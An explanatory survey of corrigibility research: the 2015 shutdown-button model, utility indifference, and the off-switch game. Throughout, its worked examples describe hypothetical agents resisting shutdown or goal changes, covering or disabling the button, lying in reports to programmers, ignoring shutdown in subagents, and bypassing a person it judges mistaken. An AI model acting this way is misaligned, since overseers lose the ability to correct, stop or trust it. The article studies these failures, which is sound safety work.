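# Formal corrigibility properties and the ordinary idea of corrigibility: how they differ and how to keep them apart

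## What does it mean for an AI system to be corrigible?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and, ideally, helps them correct it. Correction includes switching the system off and changing its goal. A corrigible system also does not manipulate or deceive the people who might correct it. Corrigibility matters because programmers rarely specify a complicated goal correctly the first time, and a capable system with a wrong goal could have both a reason and the means to stop them from fixing it.

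The word entered AI research in May 2014, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked on Facebook for a name for a concept he had. Robert Miles proposed "corrigible reasoning", using the adjective in its dictionary sense, meaning open to correction or reform. The following January, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) introduced the term to the field. The paper describes the idea informally, then gives a small mathematical model of one part of it. Much of the later work is also mathematical and relies on a handful of terms.

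### Goals, numbers and incentives

Most of this mathematics represents an agent's goals with a single utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. For a machine that collects stamps, the number could be how many stamps it owns at the end of the year. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If a dealer is certain to sell the machine 100 stamps, going to the dealer has an expected utility of 100. If an auction offers an even chance of 300 stamps or none, going there has an expected utility of 150, so the machine chooses the auction. When researchers write that such an agent "prefers" or "wants" something, they may mean only that it has a higher expected utility than the alternatives.

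An agent has an incentive to do something when doing it raises its expected utility. If the auction house admits only registered bidders, the stamp collector has an incentive to register, even though registration isn't part of its utility function. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation it might face. For example, one policy is to bid up to ten pounds on a genuine lot and ignore forgeries.

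A formal property is a condition stated in mathematics that a model agent either satisfies or does not. For example, "In every situation, the agent bids no more money than it has" is easy to state mathematically, and anyone who has the agent's full policy can check it. A proxy is a defined quantity that people use in place of something harder to define, because they can measure the proxy or prove things about it. The stamp count is a proxy for a good collection, but a warehouse holding a million copies of one cheap stamp would have a very high count without being a good collection.

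### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

Now suppose the programmers realise they meant to build a collector of bottle caps (the example comes from LessWrong's reference page *Corrigibility*) and want to change the machine's utility function. Say the machine expects to collect 1,000 more stamps if it keeps its present goal and 10 if it allows the change. Blocking the change then scores higher, even if doing so uses up 200 stamps. The bottle caps it would collect afterwards add nothing to the score, because it evaluates the change with its current utility function. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to ecosystem preservation and decides only by which choice leads to more paperclips. Häggström thinks, however, that the maximiser could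 plausibly give up its goal if a still more powerful AI issued an ultimatum.

Soares and colleagues stress that an agent can know its programmers intended something else and still have the same incentive, because their intention isn't part of what it maximizes. The knowledge may even make things worse, because the agent now has a reason to hide the error from them. The same argument applies to shutdown, since a machine that is off collects no stamps. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (MIRI, 2025) uses the example of a machine that can't fetch coffee if it is shut down.

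Soares and colleagues reject two ways of making an agent accept correction. The first is to leave the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it has something to learn from people. But an agent that must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and is unsure what satisfies them, might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better while still resisting anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The second is to subtract utility for deception. The agent would still gain if its programmers believed something false, so it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the written definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. They wanted an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers in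 the first place.

Researchers disagree about how much the argument proves about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, can count against self-preservation. Staying on could therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the part of the argument about preserving goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself instrumentally irrational, so instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goals. This objection seems less damaging to the stamp example, where the agent uses its present rule to compare whole futures before anything has changed.

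Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, allowing for agents with randomly selected desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that even this critical analysis finds a bias toward desire preservation, but concedes that knowing the direction of a bias without its size identifies an incentive and doesn't support a prediction. The same limit seems to apply to the stamp collector. The arithmetic shows which action is favoured for an agent that maximises a fixed utility function and has some means of resisting. It doesn't establish whether a particular AI system is that kind of agent.

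### The four conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues described what they wanted instead in ordinary English. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
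4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, and so it creates only agents that are corrigible too.

An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A machine that would let anyone press its shutdown button, but has talked the staff out of ever wanting to, breaks the condition on manipulation. Another machine might switch itself off on request but leave a program it wrote running. That program is a subagent, meaning something the agent builds or controls, and if it ignores the programmers, the fourth condition is broken.

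Later writers have not accepted the whole list. The LessWrong page treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as part of a "stronger form of corrigibility" and leaves it out of the primary specification because people might prefer an AI to stay passive about its own shutdown. Hudson (2024), in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, says a corrigible agent need not ensure that its subagents and successors are corrigible, and thinks designers can better achieve this by modifying the agent's end goals directly. Thorstad restates all four conditions but discusses only the first, which he modifies to allow an agent to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

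Soares and colleagues also wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", an ideal that no list of behaviours quite expresses. They admitted that they were not even close to formalising one. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, commonly credited to Yudkowsky, develops this idea. The "hard problem" is to build an agent that reasons as if from its programmers' external perspective. The programmers think that the system is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it should ask before it does anything drastic or strange. The agent should think the same about itself. If it calculates that some action has an enormous expected utility, it should suspect the calculation and consult them.

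Ordinary uncertainty does not produce this behaviour. An agent that is merely unsure which utility function is right will take the action with the highest average utility across the candidates. If it also believes that the answer depends on something in the programmers' heads, a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update on the result and carry on without them. Yudkowsky calls the missing ingredient humility. The agent would have to allow that its formula for learning from people may be wrong in a way that the formula does not already include as a possibility.

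He finds the problem interesting because corrigibility may have a simple core that would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. A principle of deference might be less detailed than human values. But he would be uneasy about relying on a version that engineers had merely trained into a system. An AI could seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then apply the same principle in some extreme way once it was more capable. He would keep specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, and treat the central principle as a second line of defence.

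### Several ideas under one word

In 2021, Koen Holtman, who had published proofs about model agents with shutdown buttons, surveyed the uses of the word "corrigibility" and found that they had diverged widely.

The narrowest use of "corrigible" concerns resistance to shutdown. Holtman suggested measuring how much an agent resists when somebody tries to press the shutdown button, with zero as the perfect score. He added that zero is not always safest, since an agent that offers limited resistance to accidental presses could be safer than one that offers none.

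Openness to goal changes is a wider idea, in which the agent lets its programmers install an improved goal while it is running. Hudson regards this as equivalent to shutting the agent down and replacing it with another AI, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a goal change. The two can still differ in practice. In Holtman's earlier simulations, a very basic agent manipulated the toy people in its world so that they updated its goal more slowly, which an agent can do without touching an off switch.

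In a blog post also titled *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) used the word for active help. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences and remain in effective control of his resources. He noted that people had often discussed corrigibility in connection with narrow behaviours like respecting an off switch, and said that he meant it "in the broadest possible sense".

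Christiano's "act-based" agents also accept correction for a different reason, which is that they consider their overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that they be corrigible. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so the design needs no "delicately balanced incentives". He therefore regards act-based agents as generally an exception to the argument from fixed goals. He also expects errors to shrink, because an agent with only an approximate idea of what the overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like a better approximation, and it will build successors that have one. Designers therefore need only get close enough, within what he calls a broad "basin of attraction". He grants that the basin does not protect against every kind of mistake, since a system that has to learn corrigibility can fail where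 its learning is unreliable.

Holtman treats active help as more or less independent of accepting correction. An agent might ask excellent questions that make people's goals clearer to them, yet refuse any update to its own goal. The stamp collector could also have a working off switch and never volunteer information about what it is doing.

Human control over the agent's goals is the broadest of the ideas. Holtman arrived at it through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal that a separate mechanism computes from its behaviour. On one reading, the agent has a single permanent goal, to maximise the signal, which nobody would ever want to change, so the problem of corrigibility disappears. On another reading, the mechanism contains the real goal, and the agent has a clear incentive to tamper with it. Holtman instead looked at the goal that the agent's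 actions reveal and asked whether people remain in control of it. Carey and Everitt (2023) take a similar view in *Human Control*, where they say that corrigibility requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. But influence is hard to measure. If an agent gradually persuades people to want whatever it already pursues, a comparison of its goal with theirs will show a steadily closer match.

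Holtman used the term "linguistic entropy" for the way "corrigibility" came to mean increasingly different things to different people. He stopped trying to reverse this drift and avoided the word as far as he could in his later technical papers. Others have kept adding meanings. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024) proposes that a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool, with a screwdriver as the central example. *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) sorts current uses into five kinds, ranging from systems that obey because they are not very smart to systems that accept correction because they are trying to do what humans really want. Some researchers, including Max Harms, still think that one simple concept underlies the different uses.

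The survey also points out that an agent that fails any item on the 2015 paper's open-ended lists is not corrigible, but an agent that provably passes every item might still fall short, because the lists may be incomplete. Soares and colleagues introduced their conditions with "at least" and wrote that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails". The second remark comes just before a separate set of five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, a case they chose because it shows the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". They wanted an example simple enough to calculate with, and a button press is much easier to put into an equation than manipulation or humility. They did not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents. But people now use "corrigible" for a machine that leaves its off switch alone, for one that accepts a new goal, for one that volunteers help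 and for one whose goals stay under human control, so it is unclear which of these ideas a formula should capture.

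## What does shutdown indifference require, and what does it guarantee?

Soares and colleagues model a situation in which programmers have one chance to press a shutdown button. The agent takes a first action, a1, from a finite set. It then makes an observation, o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action, a2, which may or may not amount to shutting down. The probability of each observation can depend on a1, so the agent's first action can change the chance of a press.

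The agent's utility function, U, scores each complete sequence of first action (a1), observation and second action (a2). The agent chooses a2 to maximize U, given what has already happened. It chooses a1 to maximize expected U, taking into account how it will choose a2.

The programmers have to combine two other utility functions, U_N and U_S, into U. U_N covers normal work and is their first attempt at writing down what they want, so it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a suitable U_S, but admit this is unrealistic. For example, if someone presses the button when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down again could keep parts of the agent running for days.

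The 2015 model makes shutdown part of what the agent is trying to achieve, because a shutdown routine added to the agent's code without changing its goal may not work. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that if the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and the agent can edit it, the search will favour deleting any routine that would reduce the number of paperclips. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system with an override that forces it to obey any shutdown instruction, but the system can still avoid situations in which a person could give one.

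### The five button desiderata

Soares and colleagues wanted U to meet at least these five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
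5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The fifth is there to make the agent useful. Without it, a machine that sat idle until someone switched it off would pass.

This list is narrower than the four informal conditions. It covers deception only when it affects a press of the shutdown button, so if the stamp collector falsifies its accounts in a way that doesn't affect the button, it violates none of the five desiderata. The list also doesn't require repairs. A machine that notices a loose wire behind its shutdown button and carries on working has no incentive to prevent a press, so it satisfies the second desideratum. The list doesn't mention changing the agent's goal either. An agent could therefore meet all five desiderata without being corrigible.

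### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown causes trouble

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns one value to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. An agent maximising U_S alone would behave the same way whether those values were 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999. In the combined function U, their size matters because the agent compares futures in which someone presses the button with futures in which nobody does.

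Let the stamp collector's U_N be the number of albums it fills. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press the button with probability 0.5, and the stamp collector fills ten albums if nobody does. It could instead first build a cover over the button, which reduces the probability of a press to 0.1 but leaves time for only nine albums. Shutting down has utility 0.

Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Covering it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the machine builds the cover.

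Theorem 1 generalises this to any two first actions where one has a lower normal value than the other but makes a press less likely. For each such pair, there is a threshold for the shutdown payoff below which U favours the action that hinders the press. The formula in the proof gives a threshold of 7.75 for the stamp collector.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake, which is valuing shutdown too highly. Suppose the machine could also sound an alarm all night, which annoys the staff, raises the chance of a button press to 0.9 and again leaves time for nine albums. If shutdown is worth more than 10.25, the machine prefers to sound the alarm. In general, if an action has a lower normal value but makes a press more likely, the agent will favour that action when the value of shutdown is high enough. Soares and colleagues thought this could be very dangerous, since an agent that couldn't reach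 its own button might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press it.

Any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems here. In this simple version of the model, Soares and colleagues suggest using the highest normal utility available, which is ten, and note that nearby values may work if the machine loses a lot of utility by manipulating. The safe range shrinks as that loss gets smaller. If the cover and the alarm each lose the machine a hundredth of an album instead of a whole one, the range is only 9.9775 to 10.0025.

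A fixed payoff can also go out of date. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects more from normal operation than from shutting down, so it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. An agent that suffers a large loss has an incentive to get the button pressed. The programmers could choose the right payoff in advance only if they knew how well the agent was going to do.

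### The correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique of Armstrong's, which calculates the adjustment separately for each first action. U is still U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, U is U_S plus a correction:

f(a1) = E[U_N given no press; a1] − E[U_S given a press; a1]

E stands for the expected value after the agent has taken a1. The first term adds the value the agent expects from normal work when nobody presses the button, which removes its incentive to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the value the agent expects from U_S after a press, which removes its incentive to cause one.

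The result is shutdown indifference, the formal property that, for each first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.

When shutdown is worth 0, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10 if the stamp collector leaves the button alone and 9 − 0 = 9 if it covers the button. With the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. Covering it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 9) = 9, so the stamp collector no longer builds the cover. The table also includes the alarm and a case where the value of shutdown is set far too high.

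| First action | Albums if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Uncorrected value, shutdown pays 0 | Uncorrected value, shutdown pays 20 | Corrected value, either payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Cover the button | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Sound the alarm | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

Without the correction, the machine covers the button when the shutdown payoff is 0 and sounds the alarm when it is 20. With the correction, it leaves the button alone in both cases, because any increase in the payoff raises the penalty by the same amount. The machine still prefers some of the three actions to others, but once it has taken one, it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

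The value of f varies only with the first action, so by the time the agent chooses a2, f adds the same amount to every option and can't change which is best. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though f is defined by what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. In a longer model with many actions and observations, f would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

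The formula also needs both outcomes to be possible. If the cover made a press impossible, there would be no cases over which to average U_S. Armstrong (2010) warned of a similar problem with the original proposal in *Utility indifference*, where an agent that discovered an outcome was impossible might have to divide zero by zero.

### Armstrong's utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had begun with an example in which a person holds a detonator, ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A sufficiently intelligent AI would first take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. Setting the utility of destruction equal to that of defection would remove this incentive, but only if the designers could say exactly what defection was and how much the AI valued it.

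Armstrong's solution was to make the AI indifferent to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and then arrange for that event to set off the explosives with very high probability. The method groups possible worlds that have the same history up to the event. Within each group, it leaves utility unchanged in the worlds where the event goes one way. For the other worlds, it subtracts their average utility and adds the average of the unchanged ones. Armstrong proved that the event's probability then has no effect on the agent's decisions before the event. The correction in the 2015 model also subtracts one average and adds another, but it uses the button press instead of a chance event.

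*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same idea with an off switch. Pressing the switch sends a signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it. Utility indifference changes only the AI's values, so that it values the two results equally. Armstrong rejected the alternative of making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the switch, because such a belief is hard to define and because giving false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

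He then extended the method to replacing one goal with another. When the signal arrives, the agent adopts the new utility function, minus the utility it expects from that function, plus the utility it would have expected from the old one if the signal had failed. The agent fully pursues the old goal before the change and the new one afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

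This leaves the agent indifferent between a successful change and a failed attempt. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* objects that a failed attempt would lead to an odd world in which people panic and try again. The post says it would be better to compare worlds where people choose the old goal with worlds where they choose the new one, but adds that this comparison also has problems.

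These methods are attractive partly because designers can apply them to a reward function they don't fully understand. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot gets a reward for each drink it serves, so it gives everybody a wristband. This has an expected reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. A corrective reward when the robot changes jobs cancels what it stood to gain from the additional wristbands, so it goes back to judging people's ages. The robot is then indifferent to the change in its reward rather than to shutdown.

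### Theorems 3, 4 and 5

Soares and colleagues proved three results about the corrected utility function. They call an agent that maximises U a U-agent, and likewise for U_N and U_S.

**Theorem 3.** If a U-agent observes a press, it chooses its second action as a U_S-agent would.

The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but how well it does so depends on U_S. If U_S rewards stopping every crane immediately, the agent will do that even if one is holding a steel beam over a street.

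**Theorem 4.** Let v_N(a) be the expected value of U_N after first action a, given no press. For any two first actions a and b, if v_N(a) is greater than v_N(b), then the expected value of U is greater after a than after b.

This follows from how f is built. After action a, the agent expects v_N(a) if nobody presses the button, and the correction makes it expect the same value if somebody does. Its overall expected value is therefore v_N(a) however likely a press is, so the agent will not give up any normal value to change the probability of a press.

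**Theorem 5.** A U-agent chooses its first action exactly like a U_N-agent that believes nobody will press the button. If it then observes no press, it chooses its second action exactly like a U_N-agent.

The agent doesn't need to believe that the shutdown button won't be pressed. The stamp collector can correctly estimate a 0.5 chance of a press and still plan as if the chance were zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a related result "effective disbelief". Imagine an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has done. It will bet on tails at any odds, because its bets make no difference to it when the coin lands heads. An agent that was certain of tails would bet in the same way. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite this work for the claim that ignoring an event is equivalent to indifference "in a certain sense". But Armstrong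 and O'Rourke's theorem applies only when the agent can't influence the event's probability, and the stamp collector can influence whether someone presses its button. A fixed reward can therefore go wrong in the ways that Theorems 1 and 2 describe, and f has to vary with the first action.

Soares and colleagues conclude that the corrected function meets the first desideratum and, on an appropriate interpretation, the fifth. It doesn't meet the other three. Theorem 6 shows that the agent will give up nothing to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands, and in a coin-toss example the agent has incentives both to cause button presses and to prevent them.

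### Manipulation that costs nothing

Theorems 1 and 2 use the phrase "manipulative action" for an action that lowers the normal value and shifts the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues stress that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, so Theorem 4 does not prove that the agent won't manipulate anyone.

An honest action can take extra effort and make the programmers less likely to press the button without being manipulative. For example, an agent might work harder to make sure that a new subagent is corrigible, which may reassure the programmers.

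Shutdown indifference doesn't rule out manipulation, because manipulating people may not reduce the number of stamps collected. Suppose the stamp collector has to write a progress report anyway, and a lie in the report would reduce the chance that someone presses the button from 0.5 to 0.1. If nobody presses it, the collector will fill ten albums whether it lies or not. Lying and telling the truth both have a corrected value of ten, so Theorem 4 gives no reason to prefer either. If the lie also persuades the staff to buy enough stamps for another album, the corrected value of lying rises to eleven, and the collector will lie.

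The same applies to tampering with the button. Carey tested what he called a "very naive" form of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system would expect once it had reached a state where someone could shut it down. The system let people shut it down when avoiding that state slightly reduced its reward, but it avoided the state when doing so slightly increased its reward, for instance because the button's parts were useful for something else. Carey concluded that this version was too brittle to rely on. Theorem 4 shows that the more careful correction in the 2015 model has the same weakness, because an agent will take the button apart if it gains normal value by doing so.

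Armstrong accepted that an AI made indifferent by his method has no motive to protect the shutdown button and may dismantle it if it needs raw materials. He therefore wrote that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". *The shutdown problem* describes the aim as a useful agent that leaves the button working and within people's control. Shutdown indifference doesn't require either of those things.

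The model also doesn't represent the programmers' beliefs separately. Lies, threats and good arguments enter it only through their effects on U_N, U_S and the probabilities of observations. If a lie and a good argument have the same effects on all of these, they are equivalent in the model. Soares and colleagues offered it only as a toy model and thought it quite likely that the eventual framework would "look nothing like" it. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat corrigibility as more general than indifference, because a corrigible agent actively helps people guide it towards better rewards. They left corrigibility of this kind to further research.

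## How can indifference to shutdown and corrigibility come apart?

Theorem 4 implies that a shutdown-indifferent agent ranks its first actions by the utility it expects from normal work, given that the button is not pressed. The agent can raise this expected utility without getting any better at its work, by arranging for something to press the button whenever the work goes badly.

### An arm that presses the button

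Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Assume that without the arm, whether the button is pressed is independent of how the coin lands.

If the agent watches and nobody presses the button, heads and tails are equally likely, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the normal value given no press is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The correction term then raises the expected value of a press to 10 as well. Building the arm is worth 10 overall, so the agent builds it.

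The coin is no more likely to land heads than before, but the agent now causes its own shutdown half the time, which violates the third button desideratum. The agent still satisfies shutdown indifference exactly, because it expects 5 if it watches and 10 if it builds the arm, with or without a press.

The second desideratum fails in the same way. Suppose an arm already presses the button on heads. If the agent leaves the arm alone, an unpressed button means tails, which is worth 0. Removing the arm raises the expected value given an unpressed button to 5, so the agent removes a mechanism that would have shut it down. Soares and colleagues point out that people could play the arm's role. If programmers tend to shut the agent down when it gets news it considers very good, it has an incentive to modify the programmers. The danger from an overvalued shutdown also returns, because an agent that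 can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing harm after every disappointing result.

Long shots also become attractive. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of filling 1,000 albums and otherwise fills none. If the stamp collector can build an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 1,000 albums and prefers it to filling ten albums for certain.

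Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour to evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they were less hopeful about how the agent would treat the machines it builds.

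### Cranes that ignore the button

Suppose an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that controls its cranes. Software that halts the cranes safely when the shutdown button is pressed takes slightly longer to write, so its normal value is 9.99, compared with 10 for software that ignores the button. U_S is 0 if the cranes halt after a press and −1,000,000 if they keep moving.

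| Software | Normal value | U_S after a press | Correction | Corrected value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the cranes | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000,000 | 10 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button because the correction subtracts the value the agent expects from U_S, which cancels the whole penalty. More generally, by Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever of two actions has the higher normal value, however small the difference and however much worse that action is according to U_S after a press.

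This is hard to fix because the same subtraction removes the agent's incentive to cause a press. It also exposes a conflict between two of the desiderata. The agent has to take the extra 0.01 if it maximises U_N until somebody presses the button, but has to give it up if it builds only obedient machines. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should sacrifice to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They rejected "at all costs", since the agent might then spend huge resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They report that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

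Carey and Everitt add that a utility-indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. For example, if the cranes have emergency brakes that are not used in normal work, and servicing them would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent lets them rust.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may also have no incentive to make sure people give it the right instruction. Suppose a crane is leaking oil into a river, and U_N doesn't depend on the river's condition. If the agent told the site manager, she would probably press the shutdown button. The agent expects the same utility whether or not she presses it, so it won't take even a minute away from building to warn her.

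### Preferring a switch that works

Shutdown indifference is therefore not sufficient for corrigibility, and the condition about repairs suggests that it isn't necessary either. Suppose a loose wire makes the stamp collector's button fail half the time, and fixing it would reduce the expected number of albums from 10 to 9.9. A corrigible agent would tend to fix the wire or at least report it. By Theorem 4, an agent with the corrected utility function would do neither if it lost any normal value by doing so. An agent that accepts that loss so that people can still stop it therefore has a different utility function, which isn't indifferent in this way. The designers could reward repairs in U_N, but they would have to think of each kind of repair in advance.

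Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give an agent a reason to keep its switch working without telling it to. Their model has a robot and a person. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is unsure how much its current plan is worth to her. She can judge the plan but can't write down her whole utility function. The robot has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without her approval, for example by disabling its off switch.
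- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her the plan and waiting while she either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the same as if the robot switched itself off. If it defers, she allows the plan when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. Deferring is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot prefers to leave the switch working.

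This robot isn't shutdown indifferent, because after it defers, it expects 10 if she leaves it on and 0 if she switches it off. It still has no reason to stop her, because she switches it off only when carrying on would be worth −10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure the plan is worth +10, and the plan is otherwise worth -10, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9. They compare this result to the standard one that a decision-maker can't expect to lose by learning something for free before choosing.

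The result depends on the person's choice carrying information. If lightning turned the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan's worth, the confident robot would get 4 by waiting and 8 by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats the person's choice as equally uninformative never does better by waiting. At best, it is indifferent between waiting and one of its other options, a finding they compare to the indifference results of 2015.

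The off-switch game is a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system tries to serve a person's values while learning what they are from her behaviour. Carey and Everitt accept that CIRL meets all four informal conditions in some toy problems. So an agent can behave corrigibly without being indifferent to shutdown, at least in those problems.

### When the robot stops deferring

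Suppose the person in the off-switch game makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. For the robot that is 90% sure its plan is good, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 10 × e, or 9 − 10e. Acting is still worth 8, so the robot bypasses her if she errs more than a tenth of the time. The robot that considers +10 and −10 equally likely defers as long as she errs less than half the time.

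Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's default choice. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very uncertain about the plan's value and she responds well to that value. The second term is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. When Δ is negative, the robot doesn't defer.

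Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Few people would object to withholding it. But by the same reasoning, the car would withhold the switch from an engineer it wrongly believed to be incompetent, and the informal condition about shutdown makes no exception for programmers the agent thinks are mistaken.

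Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve this. In the calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot's beliefs can also be wrong. Suppose its designers made it certain that the plan is worth +10 when its true value is −10. If the robot thinks there is any chance that the person will err, it prefers to act without her. When she reaches for the switch, it treats this as her mistake rather than as evidence about the plan.

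Carey built his reply around an error of this kind. In his example, one path is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The system doesn't know θ but can learn about it from her advice. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the system calculates 2 + 52θ. The faulty system calculates that the first path is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing she tells it about θ can change its decision.

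When the system is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the person loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, more than she can make up elsewhere, since her best possible result is 2. Adding a shutdown button partway along the path doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code the system to obey, and it can't bypass the button, she can get an expected value of 0.9.

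Carey writes that a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities) could cause the same problem with only trivial changes to the example. The theorem about deferring assumes that the system has correct beliefs about what people value, but people need a shutdown button most when other parts of the system have failed. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if they had made large errors elsewhere. The system would also need a small incentive to keep the module.

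An agent that is trying to serve a person can still have a reason to manipulate her. Carey and Everitt describe a person who prefers one of three options and reports which one. A CIRL agent can do slightly better than following her report by manipulating her so that the report changes in a predictable way, then inferring her real preference from the changed report. If the agent is wrong about how the manipulation changes her report, her expected utility is −2/3, compared with +2/3 if it had left her alone and done as she asked.

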